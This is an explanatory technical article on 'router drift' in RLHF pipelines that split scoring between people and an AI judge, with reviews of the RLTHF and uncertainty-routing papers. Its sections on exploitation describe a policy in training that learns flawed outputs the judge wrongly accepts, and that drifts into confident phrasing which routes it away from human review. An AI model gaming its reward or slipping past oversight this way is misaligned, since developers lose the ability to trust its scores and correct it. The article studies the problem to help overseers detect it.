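# Router drift: when a policy in training learns to exploit the outputs that only an AI judge checks

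## Dividing feedback between people and an AI judge, and why the division goes out of date

Once a language model has learned to continue text, its developers usually train it further on feedback. People, or a second language model acting as an AI judge, score the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People cost more and work more slowly than an AI judge, so some training pipelines use both. A router, which can be a rule or a small model, sends each output to a person or to the judge, usually based on an estimate of where the judge is reliable.

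That estimate is based on outputs from earlier in training. As training changes what the model writes, the judge may become much less reliable. Router drift is the growing gap between the estimate the router uses and the judge's actual reliability on the model's current outputs. This gap is harmful because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. If the judge accepts some kind of bad output and no person reads outputs of that kind, the model will tend to produce more of them.

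"Router drift" is not an established term. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of the problem separately, and no published experiment seems to combine a human/AI router, a model in training, retraining of the router and random human audits. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related experiments.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats the model in training as a policy, which gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A training program draws a prompt from a dataset, samples one or more outputs from the policy, gets a score for each, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. It then repeats the process with new prompts. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where an agent's action changes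 the situation it faces next. In RLHF, an output normally has no effect on the next prompt, and the whole output usually gets a single score. The policy does carry over from one step to the next, so it keeps producing the data for its own training.

The scores traditionally start from preference pairs. A person sees one prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, includes a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The label records only that the person preferred the second answer. That answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a learner can't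 tell from the label which of these properties led the person to choose it.

Since nobody can label every output of a long training run, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. This is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. People should then prefer A about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

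An AI judge can replace the person at either stage. It reads the prompt and the outputs, often with written criteria, and returns a choice or a score. Developers can use its choices as preference pairs for a reward model, or use its scores directly in the training loop.

Either way the score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up in strange places. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models in such unrestrained training often learn to write nonsensical text. The standard restraint is a KL penalty. Instead of the average reward alone, training maximises

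average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where the reference is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero while the two are identical, and it becomes large when the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference would hardly ever write. A large β holds the policy near its starting point; a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

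Many recent systems use a version of the loop called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced. The program samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight, with a score of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, an output gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.6 if it is one of six. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores on that prompt. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly everything fails or nearly everything succeeds, and that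 some variants drop the division for this reason.

### The router and the AI-judged region

The main reason to divide the work is money. Lambert puts a single human preference label at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from a strong language model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This difference matters in training because random errors largely cancel over many samples, while a consistent error gives the same reward every time the policy triggers it, so reinforcement learning can teach the policy to exploit it.

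A natural compromise is to spend the human budget where the judge is weakest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides feedback between people and an AI, though it chooses its human labels for a somewhat different purpose. It deals with models that must serve users with differing preferences. A limited amount of human feedback goes to selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and the model is trained on both sets.

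A router, in this sense, is the rule or model that decides which source of feedback labels an output or a pair. It might be a threshold on the judge's own confidence, a table of agreement rates for different types of prompt, or a classifier that predicts where judge and person will disagree. The AI-judged region is the set of outputs that the router leaves to the judge, with no human label. (None of this has to do with mixture-of-experts models, in which "router" means a component inside the network that sends each token to some of its sub-networks.)

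Whatever its form, a router of this kind depends on a claim such as "on outputs like this one, the judge agrees with people 96% of the time". A figure like that is an average over different kinds of output:

agreement in a group = sum over kinds of (share of the kind × agreement on the kind).

Reinforcement learning changes the shares, so the average will move even if the judge's strengths and blind spots stay the same.

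### Three changes that make a router wrong

Suppose a policy answers science questions. The judge agrees with people on 98% of answers without calculations but only 80% of answers with them. At the start of training, one answer in ten contains a calculation, so overall agreement is about 96%, and the developers decide that the judge can check all the science answers.

The simplest problem occurs when a kind of output that the judge is weak on becomes more common. If training pushes the share of answers with calculations to one half, overall agreement falls to 89%. The judge has not changed and the figures for the two kinds are still correct, but the mixture is out of date. A developer who kept the two figures separate could find the problem without new human labels by counting how many answers now contain calculations.

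Selection within a group is harder to catch. The 80% for calculations is an average over answers whose errors the judge detects and answers whose errors it misses. Perhaps it detects a wrong final unit but not a wrong constant halfway through. If the router puts both in one group, and the policy shifts towards answers with wrong constants, agreement in the group drops well below 80% while every feature the router uses stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes how an evaluator reduces a rich object to a simple score, so that very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can score the same. Optimisation then makes the policy more likely to produce whichever is easier. A router adds another such reduction, from an output to a few features or an estimated reliability.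 Counting outputs will not reveal this change, so someone has to read new ones from inside the group.

Outputs can also move between the region people check and the region only the judge checks. If the router sends an answer to a person when the judge's confidence is low, and hesitant phrasing lowers that confidence, then a person will see and reject a wrong answer written hesitantly, while the same answer written assuredly goes to the judge, which may accept it. Training can favour the assured version even if the policy knows nothing about the router, because that version earns reward more often. The share of outputs sent to people then falls. The share can also fall in a healthy run, since a policy that is really improving may write clearer answers that the judge can grade with confidence. The reduction in human review is a real gain only if the judge is right about the outputs that moved.

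Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, from concept shift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. At the level of full texts, all three changes are covariate shift, because the judge and the person would each give the same verdict on a given text as before. But the router works from features, and at that level selection within a group looks like concept shift, because outputs with identical features now have a different chance of a correct verdict. Adjusting the old figures to the new mixture corrects for the growth of a weak kind, but not for selection within a group, because there the figures themselves are wrong.

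The router makes this worse by sending people the outputs on which it predicts the judge will fail. New human labels keep arriving, so the pipeline looks well supervised, but they all come from the human-checked region. Casper and colleagues, writing about RLHF in general, observe that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled validation data from the regions the policy is exploring. In a divided pipeline, the AI-judged region has no such data unless the developers set some labels aside for it.

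### An illustration: from 1% to 36%

A short calculation illustrates how much a small flaw can grow under the KL penalty. It uses invented starting shares and describes the optimum of training, not a measured run.

Group the outputs for one type of prompt into kinds, each with a single reward. Let q be a kind's old share of outputs, p its new share and r its reward. Training maximises the sum of p × r minus β times the sum of p × log(p/q), with the shares adding up to 1. At the best choice of shares, no transfer of a little probability from one kind to another can raise the total, which requires r − β log(p/q) to have the same value for every kind. Solving for p gives

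new share ∝ old share × exp(reward/β).

Casper and colleagues mention an interpretation that fits this formula, in which training with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference with the starting model as the prior. The exponential of the reward then serves as the evidence, so a wrong verdict from the judge enters the update in the same way as a correct one.

Let β be 0.25, and let the judge give 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Acceptance then multiplies the weight of a kind of output by exp(4), which is about 55. Suppose there are two types of prompt. On both, 1% of the policy's outputs contain a flaw that the judge wrongly accepts, and the judge is right about all other outputs. On the first type, the policy cannot produce a correct answer, so the remaining 99% are plain failures. On the second, 60% of outputs are already correct and 39% are plain failures.

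| | Prompts the policy cannot solve | Prompts with 60% correct at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 0% → 0% | 60% → 97.2% |
| Flawed outputs that the judge accepts | 1% → 35.5% | 1% → 1.6% |
| Failures that the judge rejects | 99% → 64.5% | 39% → 1.2% |
| Agreement between judge and person | 99% → 64.5% | 99% → 98.4% |

The flaw is equally common on both types at the start, and the judge has the same weakness on both, but only one type has correct answers available to compete with the flaw. There, correct answers get the same 55-fold boost as flawed ones and take up nearly all the probability, so the flaw's share can never exceed 1/61, about 1.6%, however weak the penalty. On the other type, only the flaw earns any reward, and β alone determines how far it spreads. It would reach 2.7% with β at 1 and more than 99% with β at 0.1.

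A router fitted at the start would predict 99% agreement for both types and so treat them alike. After training, that prediction is still nearly right for one type but far too high for the other. The change would also be easy to miss in aggregate figures. If the unsolvable prompts make up a tenth of the data, overall agreement falls only from 99% to 95%. Meanwhile, the average reward on those prompts rises from 0.01 to about 0.36, which on a training chart looks like a policy that has begun to solve hard problems.

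The same result seems to follow from how GRPO computes its updates. If 1% of outputs have the flaw and each group has eight outputs, about 92% of groups on the unsolvable prompts contain no flawed output. Every score in those groups is zero, so the rewards have no effect. In nearly all the remaining groups, exactly one output is flawed, and it gets an advantage of about 2.6. So everything the policy learns from reward on these prompts comes from the judge's mistake.

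The calculation may overstate exploitation, because real runs stop before the optimum and a policy may never sample a rare flaw often enough to learn it. The policy may also learn to solve the hard prompts, in which case correct answers start to compete with flawed ones. But the calculation may also understate exploitation, because it treats each type of prompt separately, whereas a real policy can carry a habit from one type to another. The 1.6% ceiling also holds only as long as the judge scores flawed outputs no higher than correct ones. If it gave the flaw 1.25 instead of 1, the share on the easier prompts would reach about 4.3% and keep growing as β fell. How strongly exploitation concentrates on hard prompts in practice has to be measured.

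### The same problem under other names

Most of the relevant literature considers a single reward model and no router. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual warning that during reinforcement learning the policy gradually produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that the scores can then become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. It recommends watching for outputs with unusually high reward and weak independent support.

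*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and declines, to covariate shift, the change in the policy's outputs as it trains. A reward model that cannot represent human judgement perfectly can only approximate it, and the best approximation for outputs from an early version of the policy is not the best one for a later version. The paper concludes that even unlimited labels from the early policy, together with unlimited reinforcement learning, may fail to lead to the best policy. The argument applies fairly directly to routers. Fitting a router to a hundred thousand early outputs instead of a thousand makes its estimate more precise, but the estimate is still about outputs that the policy no longer produces.

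The closest term to router drift is auto-induced distributional shift, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. Their main example is a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In contrast, the inputs to a crash predictor trained on summer data also shift when the roads become snowy, but the predictor didn't cause that change. In a divided feedback pipeline, several components produce the shift together. The router and the judge determine which outputs earn reward, the reward changes the policy, and the policy's new outputs go back to the router.

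Krueger and colleagues mainly studied when a learner exploits such a loop for later gain. In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random quantities, and a deliberately bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. A learner trained with plain gradient descent did not exploit this. With population-based training added, an outer process that runs several learners in parallel and replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, the system could start to exploit it. Router drift does not depend on delayed gain, since a flawed output that the judge accepts is rewarded immediately. But a team that trains several policies against the same judge and keeps the highest scorer is selecting among learners in a similar way, and it may pick the policy that drifted furthest.

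Casper and colleagues apply the term to RLHF. When developers collect feedback on the policy's own samples during training, features with overestimated rewards become steadily more common in the data, and features with underestimated rewards disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they become hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing alternatives. If developers instead fit the reward model before training the policy, it tends to be inaccurate on the outputs the policy will learn to produce. The usual remedy is to collect new labels after some number of training steps, so developers have to decide how often to retrain.

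Not every shift in the policy makes its judge unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on rewards from a judge whose scores served as probabilities that an answer was correct. All 25,600 sampled answers were checked against an answer key that had not been used to calibrate the judge. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the judge never rewarded the policy too much on average, and it continued to separate right answers from wrong ones well. The policy was small, the run was short and the task had checkable answers. An average over all answers could also hide a local failure like the one on the unsolvable prompts above. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a router is out of date merely because the policy has changed. That depends on whether the new outputs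 fall where the judge is weak.

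## Human labels only for the hard cases: Microsoft's RLTHF

Router drift only occurs if the outputs change, and RLTHF (Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback) uses a fixed dataset. It divides the labelling between people and an AI, which seems to work well in this setting with very little checking of the AI's labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose the method for companies that want a language model fine-tuned to their own needs. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which sells such fine-tuning. If a customer doesn't allow the provider to read its data, the customer's own experts have to do the labelling, and their time is expensive.

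The method starts from a fixed set of prompts, each with two answers and no label. The aim is to get labels about as good as the experts' while asking the experts to label only a few of the pairs.

### How the curve divides the work

First, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair. Its prompt contains a task description, the customer's criteria and sometimes a few examples. The developers then train a reward model on these labels and run it on the same pairs. For each pair, they compute a reward difference, which is the score of the answer labeled better minus the score of the other one.

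A large positive difference means that the preferred answer has features that GPT-4o's labels favour across the dataset. A difference near zero means that the reward model found no feature that strongly favours either answer. A negative difference means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, despite training on a label that favours the other. This can happen because the reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs, and these can outweigh a single label. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the more accurate summary but picks the less accurate one in one pair, the reward model will probably still favour the accurate summary in that pair, making the difference negative.

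Sorted from highest to lowest, the differences form a falling curve with two sharp bends. Xu and colleagues call the upper bend the "elbow" and the lower one the "knee", and locate both from the curve's slope. A third point, the "reflection point", is the elbow's mirror image below zero. If the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is where the curve reaches −2. With invented values of +2 for the elbow and −0.5 for the knee, the rules work like this:

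| Reward difference | Position on the curve | Treatment of GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Above +2 | Before the elbow | Trusted |
| +2 to −0.5 | Between elbow and knee | Kept in part: the pairs nearest the knee sit out the next round of training |
| −0.5 to −2 | Between knee and reflection point | People relabel a batch, starting from the reflection point |
| Below −2 | Beyond the reflection point | Reversed without asking a person |

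The last rule treats a strongly negative difference as evidence that GPT-4o chose the wrong answer, so a human label would add little. Pairs in the middle of the curve get no human labels either. Xu and colleagues expect GPT-4o to be right on slightly more than half of them, and they prefer to use the budget on pairs that GPT-4o usually gets wrong.

That choice is debatable. A hundred human labels correct about 45 errors where GPT-4o is right 55% of the time and about 70 where it is right 30% of the time. But where it is right 30% of the time, reversing all its labels would give 70% accuracy without any human labels, and reversing them would not help in the 55% case. *Active Reward Modeling*, which also studies which pairs to label, recommends choosing pairs that have moderate reward differences and together cover the data broadly. RLTHF's baselines include no such rule.

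After the first batch of human labels, the developers train a new reward model on the trusted pairs, some of the middle pairs and the human-labelled pairs. They repeat each human-labelled pair four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. The new reward model then scores the whole collection again, which gives a new curve and a new batch for people to label. In early rounds the developers leave out a wide band of pairs next to the knee, then narrow the band as the labels improve.

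By default, selection and human labelling use only a random quarter of the dataset. People label 4% of that subset in each round, or 1% of the full dataset, so the headline figures of 6% and 7% correspond to six and seven rounds. By then, people have labelled about a quarter of the pairs in the subset. The final reward model labels the full dataset, including the three quarters left out of those rounds.

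### Results with simulated annotators

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs of replies by an AI assistant, which people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. RLTHF therefore used roughly 9,700 human labels on the first dataset and 6,500 on the second.

On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o agreed with the reference labels 74.7% of the time, and the RLTHF reward model agreed 89.6% of the time. On TL;DR, the figures were 78.8% and 88.0%. Reward models trained afterwards on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR, which Xu and colleagues describe as comparable to full human annotation.

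They also gave the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. RLTHF's gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times as large as random selection's on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. This is roughly what one would expect, because if GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, human labels on a random 6% correct only about 1.5% of the dataset.

Removing parts of the method shows how much they depend on each other. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, accuracy on HH-RLHF started at 75.0%. Five rounds without human labels raised it to 75.7%, and five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs, raised it to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. Retraining on the AI's own labels evidently did little to correct them, and new human labels had little effect until the developers gave them extra weight and removed some of the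 AI's errors.

No annotators took part in these experiments. When the method required a human label, the program looked one up in the dataset. Xu and colleagues considered both datasets noisy, so they first trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments.

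They did this because policies trained on the altered labels performed better than policies trained on the originals. But the procedure removes the judgements that are hardest for a reward model to predict, and RLTHF then uses a reward model to recover the rest, so the accuracy figures probably make the method look better than it is. The figures are good evidence that a few well-placed labels can recover a fairly consistent set of preferences. The preferences of real experts, who disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, might be harder to recover.

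The last test trained policies on the labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. For each labelled pair, DPO adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model already trained to imitate good answers from each dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its outputs with those of the same model before DPO, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

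| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling on both datasets. Xu and colleagues credit the filtering, which keeps noisy pairs out of the reward model's training data. That is plausible, but the lead is only a little over two points. With 4,000 comparisons per policy, the gap would have a sampling standard error of about one point if the samples were independent, not counting variation between training runs. The judge was also another language model. RLTHF's lead of nearly nine points over GPT-4o's labels alone on HH-RLHF is much more secure.

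### One check of the trusted labels

Above the elbow, the method relies on GPT-4o having labeled the easy pairs correctly. Before the rounds begin, the developers check this by showing people a sample from the top of the curve, less than 0.1% of the data. If people often disagree with the labels, the prompt has a basic flaw, such as an instruction to favor brevity when the customer wants detail, and needs rewriting. Xu and colleagues never had this problem in their experiments.

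For HH-RLHF, 0.1% of the full dataset is 161 pairs, and 0.1% of the quarter used for selection is about 40. A sample of 40 is enough to catch a gross failure. If GPT-4o were wrong on 30% of the trusted pairs, people would disagree with about twelve of its labels. If it were wrong on only 1%, the sample would contain no errors about two times in three, and a single disagreement would be unlikely to persuade anyone to rewrite the prompt.

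On a fixed dataset this hardly matters. Training doesn't add pairs, so the policy can't exploit an error that affects 1% of the trusted labels until it affects 30% of them. At worst, a small proportion of bad labels remains in the final dataset. Some mislabelled pairs may also fall out of the trusted region when the pairs are ranked again each round, because human labels change how the reward model scores them.

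The ranking picks out labels that break GPT-4o's usual pattern, so it is poor at finding errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4o always labels the more confident of two answers as better, even when the cautious one is. The reward model learns to score confident answers higher and assigns these pairs large positive differences, which puts them in the trusted region. Human labels from lower down the curve can correct the bias only if they include enough pairs in which the cautious answer is better. The high final accuracies suggest that no such bias affected a large share of these two datasets, but they can't rule out one that affected a small share.

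*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another pipeline that mixes human and AI labels, in which the developers test against a human-labelled validation set after every round. The AI labellers also see similar pairs that people have already labelled, so human judgements influence the AI's labels more directly. Testing after every round would reveal a mistake introduced in the third round, which RLTHF's opening check could not, but a validation set of existing pairs would still contain nothing that a policy learned to write later.

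### Putting the reward model in a live training loop

Xu and colleagues give two uses for RLTHF's output. They tested the first, which is DPO on the relabelled pairs. The second is to use the final reward model in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that also trains on the policy's own new outputs. PPO scores those outputs and rewards the policy for them at every step. DPO never does this, even though a DPO policy can also end up writing things unlike anything in its dataset.

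The reward model would have to score partly unfamiliar text from the first training step, because the pairs in HH-RLHF and TL;DR come from other, older models. Training the policy to imitate good answers from the dataset first, as with Qwen2.5-3B, makes its outputs more like that data, and a KL penalty slows its movement away from its starting point. Neither gives the developers human labels on the new outputs.

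The accuracy of around 90% doesn't settle whether the reward model is good enough for this, because it measures only how often the model picks the better of two existing answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material for Lambert's textbook, makes the general point that training for this kind of accuracy is different from training for the quality of the resulting policy. A reward model can rank nearly all existing pairs correctly and still give a very high score to an odd kind of answer that appears in none of them. PPO could then make that kind of answer more common, as in the earlier illustration, where the flaw began at 1% of outputs. RLTHF's opening check could easily miss a flaw that rare.

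RLTHF's rule for trusting labels also becomes less safe under PPO. On the fixed dataset, a large reward difference is fairly good evidence that a label is right, because nobody chose the answers to produce large differences. Under PPO, if the reward model overvalues confidence, the policy will learn to write more confidently, and its answers will score much higher than ordinary ones. A developer who applied the same curve to fresh pairs would find many of these answers above the elbow, where people no longer check.

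In the February 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. They mention PPO as an option but report no PPO experiment, and they do not say that the reward model would stay accurate on outputs the policy learns to produce. Their evidence is about the cost of labelling a fixed dataset well. RLTHF selects only from pairs already in that dataset and has no step that samples new outputs from the policy and sends some of them to people.

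RLTHF could be run again on pairs written by the current policy. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) offers some support for using fresh outputs. In its experiments, collecting a small number of expert labels on selected outputs of the model in training generally worked better than collecting them on the original seed data, except in benign conditions. Each repeat of RLTHF would add human labels, but its selection rules would still send them to the bottom of the curve. The developers would also have to keep checking random pairs from the top, where the answers of a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model would tend to fall.

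## A fixed uncertainty router inside reinforcement learning

RLTHF finishes dividing the labels before any policy trains on them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, put a router inside the training loop, where it has to deal with whatever the policy currently writes. (This is a different team from RLTHF's, despite the shared surname.)

The router chooses between two AI scorers, and no person labels anything during training. A fast reward model scores most comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, scores the rest. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would do in DeepSeek-R1's place. Wherever the router counts the reward model as confident, the policy trains on that model's score alone, right or wrong. This arrangement carries over to a human/AI router, with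 the AI judge in the reward model's place.

Results on RM-Bench illustrate the case for using both scorers. The benchmark tests whether a scorer can pick the better of two answers when their style is misleading. A leading reward model of the time was right on 46.6% of the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9%. But DeepSeek-R1 often writes more than a thousand tokens to reach a verdict, while a reward model needs about as much computation as writing a single token.

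### A preference model that measures its distance from the data

The reward model here is a pairwise preference model. It takes a prompt with two answers and outputs a single number, p, which estimates how much better the first answer is than the second. This number replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model. Xu and colleagues built the reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. They showed it each pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favour one position.

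They chose pairs because uncertainty is hard to define for single scores. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, so two models can predict the same preferences and still give very different scores. That difference doesn't measure uncertainty.

A scorer can be unsure about a pair for two reasons. People may disagree about which response is better, as with two equally good poems, and a stronger judge is then unlikely to help much. Or the scorer may have seen too few similar pairs in training, as with a number theory proof when the training data is mostly everyday requests. A stronger judge is more likely to help there, so Xu and colleagues route pairs to it based only on this second kind of uncertainty.

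They measure it with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). The preference model first turns a pair into a vector h of 4,096 numbers. SNGP converts h into a vector of features, φ, and takes a weighted sum of them to get a raw preference score, g:

φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b),  g = w · φ.

Here D is the number of features, also 4,096. W and b are random and stay fixed, while training sets the weights w. Pairs with nearby values of h get similar features, and pairs with distant values get nearly unrelated ones. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer of the network can stretch its input, which is meant to keep distances between vectors meaningful.

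After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix M that records which kinds of pair the data covers:

M = τI + sum over training pairs of s(1 − s) φφᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, s is the predicted preference probability for the training pair and τ is a small constant, 0.001. The uncertainty u of a new pair and its final preference score p are then

u = √(1 + λ φᵀM⁻¹φ),  p = g/u,

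with λ set to 10. A simplified case gives a feel for the scale. Suppose that n training pairs have exactly the same features as the new one, that φ has length one, and that the model rated each of those pairs as a coin toss. Then u is about √(1 + 40/n). Four such pairs give a u of 3.3, forty give 1.41 and four hundred give 1.05. The thresholds in the experiments run from 1.20 to 1.45, which in this simplified case means between about 90 and 36 matching pairs.

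Dividing by u also shrinks the preference score on unfamiliar pairs but never reverses the preference. The formula for u doesn't include the human labels, which affect u only by shaping h and s during training. So u measures how much similar data the model has seen, not how often the model was right about it.

### From a verdict to a policy update

The router compares u with a fixed threshold, ū. The score that enters training is

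p̃ = p if u ≤ ū, and p̃ = J if u > ū,

where J is DeepSeek-R1's verdict converted to a number: 2 if it prefers the first answer, −2 if it prefers the second and 0 for a tie.

The policy trains with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO. For each prompt, the program samples K answers and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The advantage of answer i is

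Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1) = (sum over the other answers j of (rᵢ − rⱼ))/(K − 1).

The second form uses only the differences in score between answers, so the program can replace each difference with p̃ without scoring answers individually.

If the preference model rates the first of four answers as better than the others by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, that answer's advantage is the average, 0.6, and training makes it more likely. But if the last comparison's uncertainty is above the threshold, the router sends it to DeepSeek-R1, which may prefer the fourth answer. The 0.3 then becomes −2, the first answer's advantage falls to about −0.17, and training makes it slightly less likely. The fourth answer's advantage rises by about 0.77. A single routed comparison can therefore reverse an update, but the same mistake by the preference model on a pair below the threshold goes uncorrected.

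### Better labels for the same number of calls

Before training a policy, Xu and colleagues tested the router on two fixed benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs, chosen at random. The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over each benchmark's subject areas.

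| Threshold | RewardBench: share routed | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: share routed | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0% | 87.3% | – | 0% | 68.0% | – |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
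| All pairs to DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.3% | – | 100% | 88.1% | – |

Sending every RewardBench pair to DeepSeek-R1 adds 5.0 points. Uncertainty routing gains 4.3 of those points with 42.5% of the calls, while random routing gains 1.8. On RM-Bench, at the same threshold, uncertainty routing gains 13.9 of the possible 20.1 points and random routing gains 9.1. The uncertainty estimate helps to find the pairs on which the stronger judge is useful.

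Counting calls slightly overstates the method's efficiency, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons for longer on the uncertain pairs. Routing 24.1% of RewardBench took 540 seconds when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Uncertainty routing still took less time to reach a similar score. It reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

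The two scorers also make different mistakes. On RewardBench's chat pairs, the preference model alone was right 95.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 95.5%. Combining them, with 42.5% of all pairs routed by uncertainty, raised accuracy to 98.3%.

### Smaller and less certain gains after training

The policy in the training experiment was also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained once through 19,456 prompts with four answers each, which gives six pairs per prompt and about 117,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues then tested the trained policies on three benchmarks of open-ended requests. Arena-Hard measures the percentage of answers that beat those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval measures the same percentage against GPT-4 Turbo, here corrected for length, and MT-Bench gives an average score out of ten.

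| Training | Share routed | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| No routing | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty, 1.35 | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty, 1.30 | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Uncertainty, 1.20 | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random, 1.35 | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random, 1.30 | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
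| Random, 1.20 | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

(For random routing, the threshold only sets how many pairs go to DeepSeek-R1.)

Most of the improvement comes from training with the preference model alone, which adds 3.6 points on Arena-Hard. The best uncertainty router adds another 1.7 points and beats random routing with a similar number of calls by 1.3 points. These last two differences are small compared with the noise. The reported confidence intervals are 27.6% to 31.7% for the best router, 26.5% to 30.3% for random routing, and 26.2% to 29.7% for no routing.

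Those intervals cover only uncertainty from the evaluation. Training runs with identical settings can also produce somewhat different policies because the sampled answers differ, and measuring that variation requires repeating the training with several random seeds. Xu and colleagues averaged three runs of the AlpacaEval evaluation, but they give one set of results per training setting and mention no repeated training runs.

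The table gives weak evidence that this variation matters. Two of the three randomly routed policies did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy with no routing, although DeepSeek-R1's verdicts should on average be better labels than the ones they replaced. This could be chance, or mixing verdicts of fixed size with the preference model's graded scores might itself do some harm.

Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, though the six comparisons aren't independent, because both benchmarks evaluate the same trained policies. Choosing the uncertain pairs seems likely to help the policy a little, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it improves labels.

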